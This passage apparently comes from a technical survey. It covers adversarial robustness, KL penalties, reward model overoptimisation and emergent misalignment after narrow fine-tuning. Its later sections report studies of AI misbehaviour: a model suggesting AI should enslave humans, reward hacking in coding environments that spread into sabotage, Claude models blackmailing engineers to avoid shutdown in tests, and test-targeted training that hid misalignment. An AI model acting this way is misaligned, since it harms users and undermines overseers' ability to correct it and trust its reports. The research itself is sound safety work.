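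The classifier can't tell a plus example after the L∞ attack from a minus example after the L1 attack, because in both the strong measurement points to plus and the weak ones to minus. Whatever it answers is wrong for one of them, so its accuracy over the two attacks can't average more than 50%. Real photographs are evidently less extreme, since one network classified 61.1% of them correctly under both attacks.

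### Fog, snow and other distortions

Kang and colleagues tested robustness to six kinds of distortion that an L∞ limit doesn't describe: L1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the compressed JPEG file, fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. The attacker adjusted the details of each distortion, such as the direction of the snowflakes, to cause an error. A network's score for each distortion is its accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by networks trained on that distortion.

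| L∞ limit in training | Ordinary accuracy | Score on L∞ attacks | Average score on the six others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences give little robustness to unforeseen attacks. That seems too harsh for the middle rows, where the average score on the other distortions is three times the undefended network's. But raising the limit from 8 to 16 improved the score on L∞ attacks and lowered the average on the other distortions, so a developer who tested only L∞ attacks would have chosen the network that did worse on the rest. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because repeating some of the runs with new random seeds changed the results little.

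Training against L2 attacks gave the best score of any single attack type on the six distortions, 50.7, though it didn't help against fog. Adding L∞ attacks doubled the computation and raised the score to 50.9. AugMix, which mixes random alterations of each photograph without using attacks, raised an ordinary ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2. This gain was smaller, but it took much less computation and didn't reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs.

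### What a certificate covers

Attacks can prove that a network fails on an image but not that it is safe, since a better attack might succeed. Mądry and colleagues point out that a small worst-case loss would guarantee safety against every allowed change. But their search finds only a high loss, and the true maximum could be higher. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found no outliers among the resulting losses, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that they found the maximum.

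Certified training replaces the search with a calculation that can't underestimate how much an allowed change to the image can raise the loss. One way is to track the range of every unit's output as the image varies within the limit. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this through all the layers gives a range for each class score. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for any other, no allowed change can alter the answer. Training then minimises the loss calculated from the lowest score for the right class and the highest scores for the others. The ranges are often wider than the outputs can really vary, because the same pixels may affect both a and b, so their extremes may never occur together.

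RobustBench lists one such network from 2020, with an L∞ limit of 8/255. For 32.24% of the test photographs, there is a proof that no change within that limit makes the network wrong. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 32.64%, so its worst-case accuracy lies between those two numbers. But it gets only 44.73% of ordinary photographs right. The best model without such proofs does much better both on ordinary photographs and under AutoAttack.

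Randomised smoothing works with larger networks because it doesn't need to look inside them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, is the standard reference. The classifier adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and gives the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the leading class wins with probability p, that answer can't change for any image within an L2 distance of

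σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve. With σ at 0.25 and p at 0.99, the distance is 0.58 on the scale from 0 to 1. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, that covers a change of 148 levels to one brightness value, or of 2.7 levels to all of them. It doesn't cover every change of 8 levels, because changing all 3,072 values by that much gives a distance of 1.74.

The developer has to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee carries a small chance of error. It also covers only whether the answer stays the same, and that answer could be wrong. A rotated photograph or one from a new camera is normally far outside the guaranteed distance. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that other kinds of noise give guarantees against other kinds of change, but the developer still has to choose the kind of change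 in advance.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The artificial task with weak and strong measurements also suggests why adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy. A network can stay accurate under the L∞ attack only by ignoring the weak measurements, which lowers its accuracy without an attacker from at least 97.7% to 90%.

Bunzel compared robust models with published results for the same architectures trained normally. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100 with a limit of 8/255, and by 8.5 on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255. Bunzel also reports gaps of 12.0, 29.5 and 17.9 points to the best ordinary classifier of any kind, but these include differences in architecture and training data. Extra training data can shrink the gap. On ordinary photographs, RobustBench's ordinary network is 94.78% accurate, and a robust network with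 the same architecture, trained with 20 million synthetic images, is 92.44% accurate.

Lower ordinary accuracy could also mean more mistakes in new settings. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) tested many ImageNet models on newly collected photographs and on video frames. A model's ordinary accuracy predicted its accuracy on the new images well. Most training methods meant to increase robustness didn't prevent mistakes caused by small natural changes between similar video frames. An adversarially trained network's lower ordinary accuracy therefore puts it at a disadvantage on natural changes, and its resistance to attack may do little to make up for that.

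Yet the same networks can be better starting points for learning new tasks. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), by Salman and colleagues, compared robust and ordinary networks on 12 other classification tasks, and on locating objects and tracing their outlines. The robust networks consistently matched or beat the ordinary ones, despite their lower ImageNet accuracy. Kornblith and colleagues found a similar mismatch between ImageNet accuracy and performance on new tasks when they compared losses that don't involve an attacker. Both studies trained the networks further on the new task, so the benefit is in learning from new examples. The results don't show that the networks handle unfamiliar images better without that training.

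## Fine-tuning penalties and behaviour on unrelated prompts

Adversarial training uses invented examples to cover small changes to an image, but developers who fine-tune a language model can't cover its future prompts this way, because the prompts could be about anything. Many instead assume that the starting model already behaves acceptably, and add a penalty, usually a KL penalty, for moving away from it.

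### What the KL penalty allows

For a single prompt, let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and p(y) the fine-tuned model's. The KL divergence is the sum of p(y) × ln(p(y) ÷ p₀(y)) over all possible answers, and it is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. Training maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence. With β at zero, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the objective makes no reference to the starting model, so training may erase abilities that the reward doesn't test. For any β above zero, the best solution has an exact form, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives as

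p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z.

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The starting probabilities act like a prior belief and the reward acts like evidence. β sets how strong the evidence is.

Suppose one answer has a starting probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1, and the only alternative has a reward of 0. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies 0.1 by e², or 7.39, and rescaling gives

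0.739 ÷ (0.739 + 0.9) = 0.45.

At β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the probability rises above 0.999. At β = 0.5, a probability of 0.45 gives the highest total score, 0.25. Leaving the model unchanged scores 0.1. Always giving the rewarded answer gets the full reward of 1, but the KL divergence is then ln 10, or 2.30, and subtracting 0.5 times that leaves a score of −0.15.

Rare answers are much harder to make likely. If the rewarded answer starts with a probability of one in a million, β = 0.1 raises it only to about 2%, while β = 0.05 raises it above 99%. An answer with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero. Answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so rewarding correct sums does not favour a change in tone.

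*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives this solution for a single fixed prompt. If developers could adjust a model's answers to each prompt independently, the model would keep its original answers to every prompt outside the training data. But an update for one prompt can change the answers to others, as in the models that stopped answering easy questions. A KL penalty calculated only on training prompts doesn't account for changes in the answers to prompts outside the training data.

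### A reward model outside its own training data

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. As the language model trains on the reward model's scores, it may start to write answers unlike those people compared. The scores are less reliable for such answers, as they were for unfamiliar claims in biographies. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the main purpose of the KL penalty as limiting the damage from these errors.

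In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe an early experiment on GPT-3 models that measured the damage from over-optimising a reward model. Human comparisons are expensive to collect, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then trained language models to maximise a smaller model's score, mostly without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

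The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. This decline is called overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score closely followed

d × (a − b × ln d),

where a and b are constants for a given reward model. By calculus, the score peaks when ln d = a/b − 1. It returns to its starting value at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence, so a model trained that far has lost everything it gained. Larger reward models led to better gold scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

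Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the smaller model's score but didn't measurably improve the gold score, which only settled earlier. This effect was similar to stopping training early. They warn that the result could depend heavily on their training settings.

One limitation of KL divergence is that it measures the size of a change but not whether the change is good or bad. Gao and colleagues note that a small, targeted change could greatly alter a model's behaviour while adding little KL divergence, and that a large one could leave its reward unaffected. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of only 5.9. Reinforcement learning needed far more to reach a similar score,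 so a fixed KL limit would restrict it more than best-of-n sampling.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. It also reports that smaller models and models with a smaller KL budget extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as the length of an answer. A stricter KL penalty may therefore make a model rely more on such features. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the 2022 experiment as its closest empirical predecessor, but notes that the experiment didn't find an explicit law for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons.

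### When rare errors are enormous

Kwa and colleagues asked whether a KL penalty can guarantee good results when the reward is wrong. They split the reward into two parts:

measured reward = true value + error.

The answer depends on how common extreme errors are. The probability of an error above t falls at least exponentially as t grows if the distribution is light-tailed, like the normal curve, and more slowly than any exponential if it is heavy-tailed.

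As a heavy-tailed example, suppose the starting model writes an answer with an error above t with probability 1/t². If a fine-tuned model wrote answers with errors above 10,000 in 1% of cases, this would add at least 100 to its average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.13. If it instead wrote answers with errors above a million in 0.01% of cases, this would also add at least 100, but with a KL divergence of 0.002. As the errors become rarer and larger, the KL divergence approaches zero. Nearly all of the model's answers stay the same, so their true value barely changes.

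With light tails, this strategy requires a large KL divergence. If the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), for example, the divergence is about 100 for both versions.

Kwa and colleagues prove the general result that if the measured reward has a heavy tail, some model can exceed any given average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. When the true value is light-tailed, such a model can be almost no better than the starting model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They also prove a more hopeful result for cases where the error in the reward is independent of the true value and both are light-tailed. If the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty then raises the true value without limit.

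To see which case is more realistic, they examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random text sequences with each model and used one of them to score another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. If a model produced the highest-scoring text from that search 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

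Light tails don't explain why the gold score fell in the earlier experiment, though. Gao and colleagues show that if the error were independent, normally distributed noise and the true value were also normally distributed, the gold score would rise more slowly than the measured reward but would never fall. At least one of those assumptions must have been wrong. It was most likely independence, which Kwa and colleagues also doubt holds in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on length, and the true value also depends on length once answers are padded.

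The theorem also shows only that bad solutions exist, and training might not find them. This kind of failure can't happen when the reward has an upper limit, as the abstention rewards of 1, 0 and −λ do.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour on unrelated prompts when there is no reward model. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose example answers contained security flaws. They first reported the work in 2025, and *Nature* published it in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release about the paper, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to coding, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave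 humans. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

Other training subjects can have the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports examples respectively, with 168 prompts from outside their training subjects. Each model answered every prompt eight times, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers, respectively, were misaligned.

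The effect varies widely between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models they tested showed it consistently across random seeds. Larger models were more susceptible. By contrast, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025) cite experiments that produced it consistently in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

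Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. When a model was fine-tuned on a coding task, misalignment appeared only after the model had nearly finished learning the task, so stopping early could prevent it with little loss of performance. In medical fine-tuning, early stopping avoided the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases, but this spread was harder to separate from learning the task.

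Small details of the data can mislead researchers too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length. With lengths equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The 20% figure for GPT-4o, which comes from one model and one dataset, would therefore be a poor estimate of what another fine-tuning run will do.

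Reinforcement learning can start the same process. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises an Anthropic experiment in which a model that had also trained on synthetic documents learned to cheat in real coding environments used to train Claude. It then behaved badly in other ways, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

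A model that writes bad code but is otherwise unchanged could have the same low loss on the coding examples as one that gives harmful answers to everything, which is another case of underspecification. In the 2026 paper *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied why training produces the broadly harmful model. As Kaczér and colleagues describe the findings, general misalignment takes a smaller change to the parameters than misalignment on one subject, and is more stable. Soligo and colleagues needed a KL penalty to confine the misalignment to the narrow task, and it still spread after a small amount of further training without the penalty.

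A toy model shows how this could happen. Let a model's tendency to give harmful advice be g + m on medical prompts and g on all others, where g and m both start at zero. Suppose that fitting a set of harmful medical answers requires g + m = 2.

| Solution | g | m | Size of change (g² + m²) | Tendency on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Broad | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Both solutions fit the training data equally well. Gradient descent reaches the broad one because g and m have the same effect on every training example and so receive the same updates. Penalising changes on non-medical prompts would hold g at zero, so the model would have to fit the training data through m alone. If the developer then dropped that penalty and increasing g + m still lowered the loss, g and m would start rising together again.

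A penalty on the medical prompts themselves would lower the total, perhaps from 2 to 1, but g and m would still be equal, at 0.5 each. The model would give less harmful advice on other subjects only because it had learned less from its training examples.

Real networks are far more complicated, but one search for a narrow solution in them also found none. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to steer training towards different low-loss solutions. They found no strong run that was better aligned on other questions at a similar or lower training loss. They tried only a few schedules, so a narrow solution may still exist, but it evidently isn't easy to reach by accident.

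### Penalties compared

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models need a safeguard that works without knowing what the customer's data will teach. Kaczér and colleagues compared several on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on four sets of subtly harmful answers (insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice) with about 5,400 training examples each. The methods were:

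- A KL penalty with a weight of 0.1, added to cross-entropy and calculated on the harmful training examples.
- A feature penalty on the squared distance between the model's internal signals and those of the original model.
- A persona vector, which is a pattern of internal signals associated with "evil" answers. They added it during training, so that the parameters had less need to change in that direction, and removed it afterwards.
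- Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant and leaves out that instruction afterwards.
- Ordinary helpful examples mixed into the training data, equal to 5% of the harmful ones. In one version, they selected examples that deliberately misaligned models predicted much worse than the original model did, and filtered out refusals.

They also tested whether each method let the model learn what was in its training data. They measured harmful answers on the training subject and used a harmless arithmetic task in which the symbols +, −, × and ÷ swap meanings. The first three columns of numbers are averages over the four harmful datasets, and the last is an average over the three versions of the arithmetic task.

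| Method | Harmful answers: unrelated questions | Harmful answers: training subject | Incoherent answers: unrelated questions | Correct answers: swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Feature penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% | 34.0% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% | 35.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% | 35.6% |
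| Random helpful examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% | 33.9% |
| Selected helpful examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% | 35.7% |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the harmful answers to unrelated questions and kept the model coherent. But it also removed almost half of the harmful answers to questions on the training subject and stopped the model from learning the swapped symbols. One would expect this from a penalty on the training prompts, because the right answers to the swapped sums are very unlikely under the original model, so learning them requires a large KL divergence.

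The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task that was also new to the model, answering questions in Faroese. Accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. Kaczér and colleagues therefore do not establish how much a KL penalty would hinder ordinary customers.

Persona vectors gave the lowest rate of harmful answers to unrelated questions, but they stopped a smaller model from learning school mathematics through reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a safeguard and to 88% with a KL penalty, but fell to 38% with a persona vector of the same strength as in the main experiment. Inoculation prompting didn't interfere with the mathematics training, but it prevented less than half of the harmful answers in the table. It was more effective in a larger model.

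Adding selected helpful examples to the training data gave the best overall results. It cut harmful answers to unrelated questions by about 95%, and the model still learned both the harmful subject and the new arithmetic. In the toy model, these examples affect only g, because they add loss terms for prompts outside the training subject. They also worked for insecure code when the misaligned models used to select them had trained only on legal, medical and security advice. The main drawback is that more than a tenth of the answers were incoherent, though fewer than with no safeguard.

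Small differences in the table mean little, since each result comes from a single run and the unrelated prompts were just eight questions in three formats. Kaczér and colleagues also used one setting per method in the main comparison, but found the results very sensitive to these settings, so the feature penalty might have a larger effect at a different strength. *Selective Generalization*, which tried to confine harmful medical advice to medical questions in another small model, also plots a trade-off between task performance and alignment for each of its methods.

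### Changing the examples instead

If a few hundred helpful examples can do more than a penalty, the choice of examples deserves as much attention as the objective. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic chose training examples to address misbehaviour in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Most of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the tests they acted on their own with software tools.

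The researchers generated thousands of scenarios that resembled three tests of misbehaviour (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). In each scenario, an AI system had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the system didn't act unethically. The average rate of misbehaviour on the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

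They then generated new responses to the same kind of scenario, with temporary instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%. Both datasets showed the right actions, and the model learned from both by imitating text, so the improvement came from the reasons that accompanied the actions. Nearly tripling the data lowered the rate to about 1%.

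A very different dataset did equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model never has to act. The quality of the advice mattered. In the last step of making the dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases instead of about 1%.

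The advice data also gave the best result on a separate, automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the tests had improved the test scores without reducing misbehaviour on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. It had trained on test-like scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Google's October 2026 safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), likewise describes a small training run in which penalising a model's written reasoning affected its disclosures more than its actions.

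It's less clear that the reasons alone made the advice data generalise, because it differed from the test-like scenarios in its subjects and the model's role as well as in how it presented ethical reasoning. A fairer test would compare advice with and without reasons on the same audit. The improvement from 15% to 3% does separate the effect of the responses from that of the scenarios, but only on tests that resemble the training data.

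Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training has gaps, the model falls back on what it learned about AI systems in pretraining, including from science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This resembles how models fall back when asked unfamiliar trivia questions, except that here the fallback comes from pretraining.

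They therefore tried to change the fallback. Before teaching a model to hold conversations, they trained it on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. They didn't write any of the stories to target the tests. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% with a large, carefully made collection. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers don't know which features of the stories are responsible. They wrote many about characters who handle criticism and difficult conversations calmly, but they say any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might have worked as well.
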